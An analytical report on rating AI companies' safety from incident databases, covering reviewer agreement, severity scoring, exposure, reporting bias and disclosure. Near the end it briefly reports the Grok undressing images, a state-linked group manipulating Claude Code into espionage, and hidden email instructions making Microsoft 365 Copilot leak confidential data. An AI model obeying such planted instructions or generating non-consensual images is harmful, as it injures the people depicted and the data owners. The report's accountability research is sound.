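X and Y match on two incidents and differ by one step on the other two. Their squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing each of X's ratings with each of Y's gives an average squared difference of 2, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. X and Z match on three incidents but differ by two steps on the last one. Their squared differences average 1, and random pairing again gives 2, so kappa is 0.5. One large disagreement lowers kappa more than two small ones, which makes sense for severity.

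A kappa of 0.31 means that the MIT reviewers' squared disagreements were 69% as large as they would have been if the ratings had been paired at random. MIT calls this "fair", following a standard set of labels, but agreement this low is weak support for a number that will affect a company's grade.

The pilot's kappa may understate how well the reviewers agreed, because kappa can be low when nearly every rating is the same. If two reviewers each give nine incidents a 1 and one incident a 2, but choose different incidents for the 2, they match on 80% of ratings and their kappa is −0.11. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so the pilot probably had many 1s. But reviewers can easily agree that a chatbot conversation did no damage to infrastructure. A rater of companies needs to know how well reviewers agree on the harms that did occur, which the overall kappa doesn't show.

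### How eight language models compared

After rating separately, the two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. MIT then compared eight language models' ratings with the consensus. Several models matched or beat the 0.31 baseline on severity without any change to their instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it by the widest margins. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best across all five classification schemes in the pilot.

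MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it gave the same answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%. This is an average over all five schemes, so its consistency on severity alone could be higher or lower. Haiku 4.5, one of the three best on severity, was the least consistent, at 69%. Consistency is useful because it reduces noise, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since a model that rated every harm "negligible" would be 100% consistent.

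MIT concludes that classification by language models is a workable way to scale up the tracker, with accuracy comparable to the human baseline. This may be good enough for tracking broad trends, but it isn't for grading companies, which requires deciding whether a particular death or outage has the right rating. A model can beat a baseline of 0.31 and still make many errors.

The comparison was also uneven. The human baseline compared two reviewers' individual ratings, each with its own mistakes. The models were compared with the reviewers' consensus, which was easier to match because discussion had presumably removed many of those mistakes. If both reviewers misread a sparse report in the same way, a model that made the same mistake would also score well.

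Other evidence points to frequent small errors. Mylius's spot checks of an earlier version suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that these differences were more common for harms that aren't naturally measured in numbers, such as damage to democratic norms. The pilot did not cover the tracker's three new types of harm, two of which matter most for the Raine and Grok cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still says on the tracker's main page that it has not completed a systematic validation study.

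### How a one-step disagreement changes a ranking

Suppose companies A and B have eight incidents each. Two reviewers agree that seven of B's incidents are level 2 and one is level 3, and that six of A's are level 2. The first reviewer rates A's other two incidents level 3, and the second rates them level 2.

The rater could use linear weights, in which a level 2 incident counts 2 and a level 3 incident counts 3, or steep weights, in which each level counts ten times as much as the one below (1, 10, 100 and so on).

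| | Company A | Company B | Worse company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, linear | (6 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 18 | (7 × 2) + 3 = 17 | A |
| Second reviewer, linear | 8 × 2 = 16 | 17 | B |
| First reviewer, steep | (6 × 10) + (2 × 100) = 260 | (7 × 10) + 100 = 170 | A |
| Second reviewer, steep | 8 × 10 = 80 | 170 | B |

When reviewers disagree by one step on the severity of two of the sixteen incidents, the companies' order reverses under both sets of weights. Linear weights keep the scores close enough for a reader to see that the companies are nearly level, but steep weights make A look either about 50% worse than B or less than half as bad, depending on the reviewer.

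Linear weights can understate differences in severity. MIT FutureTech's anchors for financial loss rise by a factor of 100 at most steps: level 2 starts at $10,000, level 3 at $1 million and level 4 at $100 million. Linear weights would treat a $50 million loss as only one and a half times as bad as a $50,000 loss. But steep weights exaggerate differences at the boundaries. If each level counted ten times as much as the one below, a $1.1 million loss would count ten times as much as a $900,000 loss.

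Severity levels are ordinal, which means that they rank harms but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. Giudici and colleagues make this point about incident data in general, and *AI Harmonics* (2025), which compares harms in the AIAAIC Repository, also treats severity as ordinal. Any set of weights therefore adds a judgement about how far apart the levels are.

A rater can sometimes avoid that judgement by counting how many incidents each company has at or above each severity level. If company A has at least as many as company B at every level, and more at one of them, A is worse under any weights that rise with severity. Otherwise the order may depend on the weights. For example, suppose A has ten level 2 incidents, and B has four level 2 incidents and one level 3 incident. A is worse if the levels are weighted 2 and 3 (20 to 11), but B is worse if they are weighted 10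 and 100 (140 to 100). In such a case the rater should publish both results.

### Grok's images and the number of victims

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated the scale from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sample (65%) were sexualised, equivalent to about 3 million of all the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate of 23,000 for images of children.

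The New York Times (2026) gave a lower estimate, 1.8 million. The sampling error on CCDH's 3 million is only about 30,000 either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The definition matters more than the sample size here. The newspaper counted only images of women, over nine days, and described its estimate as conservative. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of images showed people in minimal attire.

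None of these figures counts victims. One person may appear in many images, and according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. AIM's summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all 3 million images non-consensual.

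The AI Incident Database (AIID) treats the episode as one incident, *Incident 1329*, with 29 reports and no severity rating. It separately lists a case in which users had Grok sexualise images of Renée Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis. A plain count of incidents therefore gives the case with one named victim the same weight as the case with all the others. Yet even if only one in 10,000 of the 3 million images showed a different person who hadn't consented, Incident 1329 would have 300 victims. Unlike a composite record, it describes one episode with one system, so the rater has no reason to drop it.

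A single severity level works poorly here because it combines how badly each person suffered with how many people suffered. MIT FutureTech's scale puts major rights violations "affecting thousands" at level 3 and systematic ones affecting hundreds of thousands or more at level 4, so Grok's rating would depend on a number of victims that nobody knows. The scale's anchors for discrimination include no numbers.

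### A procedure for rating severity

A rater can avoid much of this confusion by scoring each incident separately on how badly the worst-affected victim was harmed, how many victims there were, and how strong the causal link is. Perset and colleagues' reporting form similarly has separate fields for severity, the amount of harm and the AI system's relation to the incident. The rater should fix the scoring anchors in advance, like the inclusion rules, and the set below is one option.

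| Score | Seriousness | People or organisations harmed | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or small loss, easy to put right | 1 | The harm would probably have happened anyway |
| 2 | Treatable injury, or a loss that takes weeks to put right | 2–99 | The AI system made the harm more likely or worse |
| 3 | Lasting harm, such as permanent injury, loss of livelihood or sexual images of a child in circulation | 100–9,999 | The AI system's output or action was the harm, or led straight to it |
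| 4 | Death | 10,000–999,999 | |
| 5 | | 1 million or more | |

The causal link needs its own score, as an example from medicine illustrates. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the potential harm of bad medical advice on a World Health Organization scale that runs from none to death. An incident counts as "death" only if, on the balance of probabilities, it caused the death or brought it forward. This works when a clinician can judge the cause. In a disputed lawsuit, the rater would have to decide whether the incident caused or hastened the death before recording that someone died.

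Three incidents show how the scores work. A range means that the evidence doesn't settle the score.

| Incident | Seriousness | Number harmed | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Adam Raine | 4 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Grok images | 3 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Gemini website outage | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 |

The causal score for Raine covers both the family's account and OpenAI's. Grok would score 5 for the number harmed only if about one image in three showed a different victim, which seems unlikely. The outage harmed the software developer and possibly some of the site's users.

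Two people should score every incident without seeing each other's scores. If there are too many incidents for that, both should score all the serious ones and a random sample of the rest. A third person can give them a short statement of the facts that leaves out the company's name, though some products will be easy to recognise. Mylius's tool similarly rated severity from a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

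Narrow questions should also help raters agree. Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched specific descriptions, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle. Agreement averaged 0.56 on one topic and 0.68 on the other. These figures aren't strictly comparable with MIT's 0.31 because they are ordinary kappas for yes-or-no answers, but it is easier to agree on "Did anyone die?" than on "Was this severe?" A rater can turn most anchors into narrow questions like the first.

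The rater should calculate agreement before the two people discuss their answers, and publish it separately for each of the three scores. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for their own labels, which don't include severity. Their two coding models agreed at 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.73–0.80 on where the harm arose, a difference that one overall figure would have hidden. For severity, the rater should report the share of exact matches alongside the weighted kappa, then report both again for only the incidents that at least one person scored above 1.

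Discussion will resolve some disagreements, such as when one person missed a fact. If a disagreement remains, the rater should keep both scores as a range. Averaging a 2 and a 3 to get 2.5 would hide the disagreement and assume that the severity levels are evenly spaced. The rater can then calculate each company's result twice, once with all the low scores and once with all the high ones. In the earlier example, this gives A 16 to 18 under linear weights and 80 to 260 under steep ones. B's results of 17 and 170 fall within those ranges, so the rater should treat the two companies as tied.

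## Comparing companies of different size and visibility

Severity scores alone don't make two companies' records comparable. A company with more users has more chances to cause harm, and journalists are more likely to write about harms at a company they already follow. The number of records a rater should expect to find depends on both:

expected records = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

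Exposure is the amount of use, the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm becomes a public record. A safety rating should reflect the harm rate, but a rater can only count records.

Suppose company A is large and heavily covered, while company B is smaller and gets little press.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 100 million |
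| Harms per million users in a year | 2 | 5 |
| Harms in a year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reporting probability | 6% | 2% |
| Expected records | 60 | 10 |
| Expected records per million users | 0.12 | 0.10 |

B's products cause harm two and a half times as often as A's, but A has six times as many records. Dividing by users still leaves A looking slightly worse, because each of its harms is three times as likely to reach a database. To correct for both factors, a rater would need this calculation:

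A's harm rate / B's harm rate = (A's records per user / B's records per user) × (B's reporting probability / A's reporting probability)

In the example, this gives 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is the true ratio of 2 to 5. A rater who doesn't know the reporting probabilities can still work out how unequal they would have to be to change the ranking. A's recorded rate is 1.2 times B's, so B's true rate is higher if A's harms are more than 1.2 times as likely to be recorded.

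Chance also matters when counts are small. If harms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of records is about 5 to 18 for a count of 10, and about 46 to 77 for a count of 60. The interval for B's recorded rate is therefore about 0.05 to 0.18 per million users, which contains all of A's (0.09 to 0.15).

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues developed a framework for telling whether a rise in harm means that AI systems have become more dangerous or that more people are using them. They took the approach from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size.

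The analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and give each estimate a tier based on its evidence.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources |
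| 3 | Public figures don't support even a rough estimate, so experts give a plausible range |
| 4 | The analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate. When exposure is rising, the framework classifies the trend as "mitigating" if harm per use is falling and "escalating" if harm per use is also rising. It has two more categories for falling exposure, and "unclassifiable" for trends where the evidence is too weak or unclear to choose a category.

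Incident databases usually provide only a lower bound on the true number of harms. That bound holds when the recorded harms are established, but a database full of unproven allegations could in principle list more harms than occurred.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors shows when to abstain from estimating a trend. They found two documented US cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but there is no systematic count for state and local police, who run most searches. Because the known searches outnumber the documented cases by roughly 10,000 times, the framework gives no trend. Mengesha and colleagues consider this useful because it identifies the missing data.

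### The self-harm case

Their main case asks how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. It compares 2024 with 2025. No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built both estimates from partial sources:

1. **Users.** They combined ChatGPT's weekly user numbers with its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users in the US. On this estimate, weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
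2. **Exposure.** They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** OpenAI had also published results on how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

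Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classified this as "mitigating", with medium confidence. They then ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

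This result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The same estimates of users and conversations go into both harm and exposure, so they mostly cancel when the analyst divides harm by exposure. That leaves OpenAI's share of undesirable responses, averaged over the months. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore mainly reflects OpenAI's own evidence that ChatGPT improved, applied to every other chatbot. OpenAI also measured those shares on conversations it considered challenging, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high.

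The incident databases had almost no influence. Even the highest AIID total for 2025, which came mostly from composite records, was about 110,000, far below the estimate of 4 million.

### From periods to companies

A comparison over time can work even if databases miss most harms. If a database captures 3% of a certain kind of harm in both years, the 3% cancels out when the years are compared. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases matter less for trends than for absolute numbers. A constant capture rate is a strong assumption even for one product, because a prominent lawsuit can lead journalists to look for similar cases.

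Comparing companies instead requires assuming that a harm at one company is as likely to be recorded as the same harm at another. If a database recorded 6% of company A's harms and 2% of company B's every year, it would show each company's trend correctly but overstate A's harms relative to B's by a factor of three.

A rater also has to ask the same question about each company. An adapted version might be "Each year, in how many conversations between US adults and this company's consumer chatbot does the user mention suicidal thoughts and the chatbot encourage them?" To answer it, the rater needs one definition of a harmful response for all companies and a separate exposure figure for each. The self-harm case can't supply either, because it relies on the assumption that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

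The companies being compared should also have similar users. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. A higher incident rate for Character.AI could reflect a more dangerous product, more vulnerable users or both. A rater might reasonably hold a company responsible for offering such a product to children, but should argue this openly rather than leave it implicit in the rate.

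### Exposure figures that don't match

Companies and analysts publish several measures of use, and each covers a different part of it.

| Measure | Example | Problem for comparing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly users | About 850 million weekly users of ChatGPT in December 2025; 45 million monthly users of Character.AI in 2025 | Leaves out how much each person uses the product, and most use through other firms' products |
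| Messages | Daily messages to ChatGPT, with figures from 2024 | One message may be a short question or the start of hours of work by an agent |
| Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Total tokens across providers | Models that reason at length use far more tokens for the same task |
| Business spending on API access | Annual estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures | Leaves out consumer use, and prices change |
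| Downloads of open-weight models | Counts on model-hosting sites | One download may serve millions of people or nobody |

Even weekly and monthly user counts can't be compared directly. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each month, of whom 40 million use it every week and 60 million use it only once a month. If the once-a-month visits are spread evenly, about 14 million of those 60 million people use it in any given week, so the company can report either 100 million monthly users or about 54 million weekly users. A rater who used the monthly figure for this company and a weekly figure for a rival could make this company's harm rate look about half as high as it should in the comparison.

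Token counts vary for reasons unrelated to risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Google's count is particularly inflated because Google runs AI on every search query. The paper also combines five measures of use into an index, which puts total use in 2025 at about 19 times its 2023 level. Leaving out one measure changes that figure to between 15 and 34 times, depending on which one is dropped.

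When a rater divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as number of users, both figures should cover the same kind of use. Suppose companies C and D have 24 incidents each. C has 300 million consumer users and D has 100 million, so D's rate appears to be three times C's (0.24 against 0.08 incidents per million users). But if only 18 of C's incidents and 6 of D's involve their consumer chatbots, both companies have 0.06 consumer incidents per million users. To calculate a rate for the remaining incidents, the rater needs a measure of API use, which may not be available.

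An open-weight model may have no usable denominator for an incident rate, because companies that host the model can count use on their own servers but not on private computers. In that case, the rater should report the incidents without a rate.

### Which harms become records

A harm has to pass through six stages before it appears in a database. Someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply. If each stage lets through 90% of company A's harms and 80% of company B's, 53% of A's harms become records, about twice B's 26%.

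Incident databases are most likely to record dramatic harms to articulate, English-speaking consumers. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the US with a credit-scoring system that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The scoring system might harm far more people, none of whom has the means to sue or attract a journalist. A company that sells consumer chatbots will therefore probably have more records than one that sells scoring software, even if both do equal harm.

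Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In their sample of 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76%. Much of that share must reflect how many people use their products, so the figure doesn't measure the bias.

The AIID depends partly on what its contributors happen to read. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submitted articles they had come across without searching for them. Some use translation software to cover other languages. This coverage matters for scams because they often exploit a person or institution that people in one country trust, and local newspapers may be the only ones to report them (AI Incident Database, 2026).

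News organisations in different countries also cover different risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that malicious use of AI came up in 31% of the US articles in its sample and 39% of the Australian ones. A rater needn't correct for a gap this small, but it does suggest that a company's main market can affect which of its harms get attention.

News coverage also varies widely between incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI risk news, groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Nearly 30% of the incidents have only one report, while about 3.5% have more than 20. Since so many have only one, many other incidents probably have none and are missing from the data. These gaps matter most for little-known companies, whose incidents may be reported only if one local journalist covers them.

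### Waves of attention

Press interest also changes over time. In the AI Incident Database's analysis of its reports, coverage of robot accidents fell after 2018 while coverage of self-driving vehicles kept growing. By 2019, coverage had shifted towards wider social effects, such as those of predictive policing. A robot maker's record could have improved over those years just because journalists had lost interest.

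The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses data from AIM, where the monthly number of incidents and hazards has been rising. The study sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes' shares grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell.

The OECD also notes on the monitor's main page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Using this share helps correct for growing press coverage, but it doesn't correct for exposure. AI news includes product launches, investments and share prices, so more business coverage would lower the share of incidents without making any product safer.

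A rater could try the same correction for companies by dividing each company's number of incidents by the total amount of news about it. The ratio would roughly show whether a company has many incidents for its visibility. But it would also reward publicity, since a company could improve its score by announcing more products. A serious incident also generates news, which would enlarge the denominator and partly hide the incident. The ratio is more useful for flagging that two companies get very different amounts of coverage than for scoring them.

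### When a company's own report counts against it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. Its investigation uncovered an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored. According to Fortune (2025), the group had manipulated Claude Code into trying to infiltrate about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and some of the attacks succeeded.

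Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November in a blog post and a full report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company investigated and stopped the operation and how it worked to detect similar abuse. The company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The disclosure then became an entry against Anthropic. The AIID links Inc.'s *Anthropic Has Some Key Advice for Businesses* (2025) to Incident 1263, which has 34 reports. The Future of Life Institute later listed the campaign on Anthropic's incident sheet.

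There is a case for counting this incident, because attackers used Anthropic's product to do harm and its safeguards didn't prevent them from starting. But outsiders would have struggled to discover it. An organisation may notice that someone has broken into its network without learning which AI model the attacker used. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the incident, its count would probably have been one lower, even though its product would have been no safer.

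The more a company looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, the more a rating based on incident counts penalizes it. Suppose attackers run 20 campaigns through company E and 20 through company F. E detects 15 and publishes reports on 10, while F detects 4 and publishes a report on 1. E gets 10 records and F gets 1, although attackers misused their products equally often and E stopped more of the campaigns.

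Anthropic has also shared data on a larger scale. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches drew on Anthropic's data on 793 malicious actors who had violated its policies. A database that counted each actor as an incident would list hundreds of entries under Anthropic because the company had helped security researchers. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies control what they disclose and that outsiders can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

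### Better detection, more violations

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* found signs of the same problem when it compared incidents with use. Its incident index includes figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts, reports to child-protection authorities and other moderation actions. The index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew much faster, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

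The ratio fell far less when the paper used only OpenAI's figures. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so violations per message fell by about 12%. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have been finding a larger share of violations, since companies that invest more in detection find more of them. Harm per message could therefore have fallen faster than the ratio.

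If a company halves its violations from 100 to 50 per million messages but raises its detection rate from 20% to 60%, it will find 30 violations per million instead of 20. Its published violation rate would rise by 50% even though its product had become safer.

Moderation figures also include harm the company prevented, for example by banning an account before the user could do any damage. A rater can use these figures to describe how a company enforces its rules, but shouldn't add them to the company's incident count.

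For ordinary incidents, the rater can record whether each one came to light through the company, an outside researcher, a journalist, or a victim, court or regulator. The rater can then compare companies using only incidents that outsiders found or could readily have found without the company's help. Incidents that depend on the company's own disclosure belong in a separate list. Excluding everything a company announces would be a mistake, because the company could then keep a public failure out of the comparison by announcing it first.

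How problems are discovered can greatly affect what the records show. Kumar and colleagues sorted 487 records about AI agents by how they came to light. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. One security website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. A company whose products interest that website's researcher could easily have more records than a rival with worse security.

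### How older fields handle the problem

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long warned that the reports it receives about drug side effects can't show how often those effects occur. It doesn't receive a report for every case, a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the effect, and publicity affects how many people report. AI incident databases have all three problems.

Drug regulators partly avoid the missing denominator by comparing proportions of reports. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, against 1% for other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look. A rater could do the same with companies. Suppose self-harm accounts for 12 of company A's 60 records (20%) and 5 of company B's 10 (50%). If journalists cover all of A's harms three times as heavily as B's, that difference doesn't affect the percentages. The method needs only consistently labelled records,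 but it can't show that B causes more self-harm per user, because B may just cause fewer harms of other kinds.

The FDA can estimate actual rates of harm from insurance claims and health records, which show how many patients took a drug and what happened to them afterwards. The equivalent for chatbots, which no public database offers, would be a sample of conversations from every company, judged by independent reviewers using the same definition of harm.

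US crash reporting for automated vehicles comes closer to what a rater needs. Since 2021, the road safety regulator has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that automated vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By those estimates, the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, although the total number of crashes nearly doubled. The simulation gave this "mitigating" result a weight of 91%.

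Comparing operators is harder even with these data. Waymo, the largest, accounted for 68% of the crash reports and about 49% of the miles driven as of May 2025. At face value, its vehicles had about 2.2 times as many reported crashes per mile as everyone else's:

(68/49) / (32/51) = 2.2

But the two shares may cover different periods, and Waymo may drive in busier places or report crashes more thoroughly. The regulator cautions that its counts aren't adjusted for miles driven and that companies differ in how much crash data their vehicles record.

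Mengesha and colleagues averaged the 68% and the 49% to estimate Waymo's share of all miles in 2025. But 68% is a share of crashes, and treating it as a share of miles assumes that all operators have the same crash rate per mile. The industry trend holds with either share alone, since the 2025 rate would be roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below 9.4. A comparison between operators would be circular, however, because the estimate already assumes that their crash rates are equal.

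Aviation keeps voluntary reports separate from accident rates. NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other staff, and merges multiple reports of the same event. Even so, as Kumar and colleagues note, NASA states that these reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend. Accident rates are the number of accidents that operators must report by law, divided by official figures for flights or hours flown. The voluntary reports help people find out what went wrong, which is also the AIID's original purpose.

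Surveys of victims can help estimate the reporting probability. Research cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, the number of victims would be about 20 times the number of complaints. A similar survey of people who use different chatbots could show whether one company's victims are more likely to complain than another's, though it would miss people who had died or didn't know that AI was involved.

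Epidemiologists also estimate unseen cases from the overlap between two lists. If one database has 60 of a company's incidents, another has 40 and they share 24, the estimated total is 60 × 40/24 = 100. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and AIM both rely on news, so their overlap is probably too large and the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own sources and conclude that you can't tell from duplicates how many events nobody disclosed.

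### When a comparison can survive unequal reporting

A rater without good estimates of reporting probability can still draw some conclusions. Suppose company G is large and well covered, with 30 recorded incidents of one kind among the 500 to 600 million users of its consumer chatbot. Company H is smaller and less visible, with 20 among 50 to 80 million users. G has 0.05 to 0.06 recorded incidents per million users and H has 0.25 to 0.40, so H's rate is four to eight times as high.

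If journalists miss more of H's incidents than G's, the true gap is even larger. Unequal press coverage therefore can't explain why H looks worse. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap. The rater should still check whether H's users are more vulnerable and whether H disclosed more of its own incidents. If neither explains the gap, the rater can reasonably conclude that H has the higher harm rate for this product and this kind of harm.

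The opposite result, where the well-covered company has the higher recorded rate, is much weaker evidence because coverage may explain some or all of the gap. Company A's recorded rate at the start was 1.2 times B's. A small difference in reporting would account for that, so the rater should decline to rank them. A rate 30 times as high would be hard to explain by coverage alone. Between these extremes, the rater should publish the break-even figure and any evidence that the reporting gap is smaller or larger than that.

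## What the databases miss about developer conduct and which other records can help

Even an accurate harm rate would measure only how often a company's products hurt people. A safety rating usually also covers the company's conduct: what it knew about a risk, whether it tested for that risk and what it decided to do. People disagree about how much incident databases can contribute to that part of a rating.

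### Two views of incidents as evidence of conduct

Raters can use incident records to check a company's claims against results. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes an AIID record about a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hospital, the program had significantly higher error rates than its developer had advertised. A rater who read only the developer's own material would not have known this.

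Incident records also come mostly from outside the company, and they are public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which publicity seems to have changed behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. But news-based databases don't require every developer to disclose the same kind of record, as the mine operators had to, or measure systems directly, as the audit did.

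The argument against rating developers on incident databases is that a harm record shows the outcome but rarely the decisions that led to it. Suppose two chatbots give the same dangerous advice. One developer had tested for the problem and thought it had fixed it, while the other had ignored warnings from its staff. The two records could look identical. Databases also contain few near misses and little about how companies use their own models before release.

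Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability. A company is less likely to volunteer information to an agency that might fine it. They studied nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that eight have reporting systems besides independent databases. They doubt that databases alone can do more for accountability than raise public awareness of harms.

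A rater can use incidents to find out that something went wrong, and then check other records for what the developer knew and did.

### Does naming the company bring accountability?

Richards and her co-authors examined what happened after incidents became public. They used all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025, then read the reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged "response". The AIID defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system.

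The paper's main finding is that accountability was no better when the responsible party was identifiable. When one organisation was both developer and deployer, it was clear who should answer. These cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses.

These percentages can be converted into approximate response rates.

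| Who was responsible | All incidents | Incidents with a tagged response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation, as developer and deployer | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Nobody known | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| All other cases | 439 | 18 | 4% |

The gap between 45% and 33% comes almost entirely from incidents where nobody was known to be responsible. About 80% of those involved deepfakes, and their "responses" came from victims, parents, schools and legislators because there was no company to reply. Without that group, incidents with one clearly responsible organisation had about the same response rate as the rest. The figures therefore don't show that companies reply less often when they are clearly responsible.

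The content of the responses is stronger evidence. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met the AIID's own definition. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. Richards and colleagues found that these companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would change. Many of the other tagged reports quoted a company blaming a supplier or a customer.

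Legal pressure seems to have mattered more than publicity. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved users harmed by a product that the same company had developed and deployed. In three, authorities held the company to account, sometimes under existing trade or data law. Most of the other four led to little more than an acknowledgement or a temporarily disabled feature. Seven cases are too few to prove that legal pressure matters more, but they are a reason to check regulators' files as well as news stories.

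The study also found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language model. A rater who scores responses should allow for this, because a model developer may never have been asked publicly about an incident in someone else's product.

### What it takes to establish a cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. They group the possible causes under three headings:

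- **System factors:** training data, human feedback, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors:** an unclear task, a faulty tool, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors:** the agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice badly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

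To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They also need technical documentation, a history of recent changes and details of the tools. The AIID and the OECD's monitor are based on public reports, which normally contain none of this.

In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public notices described the problem, and Microsoft fixed it. But outsiders could not tell from the notices whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway.

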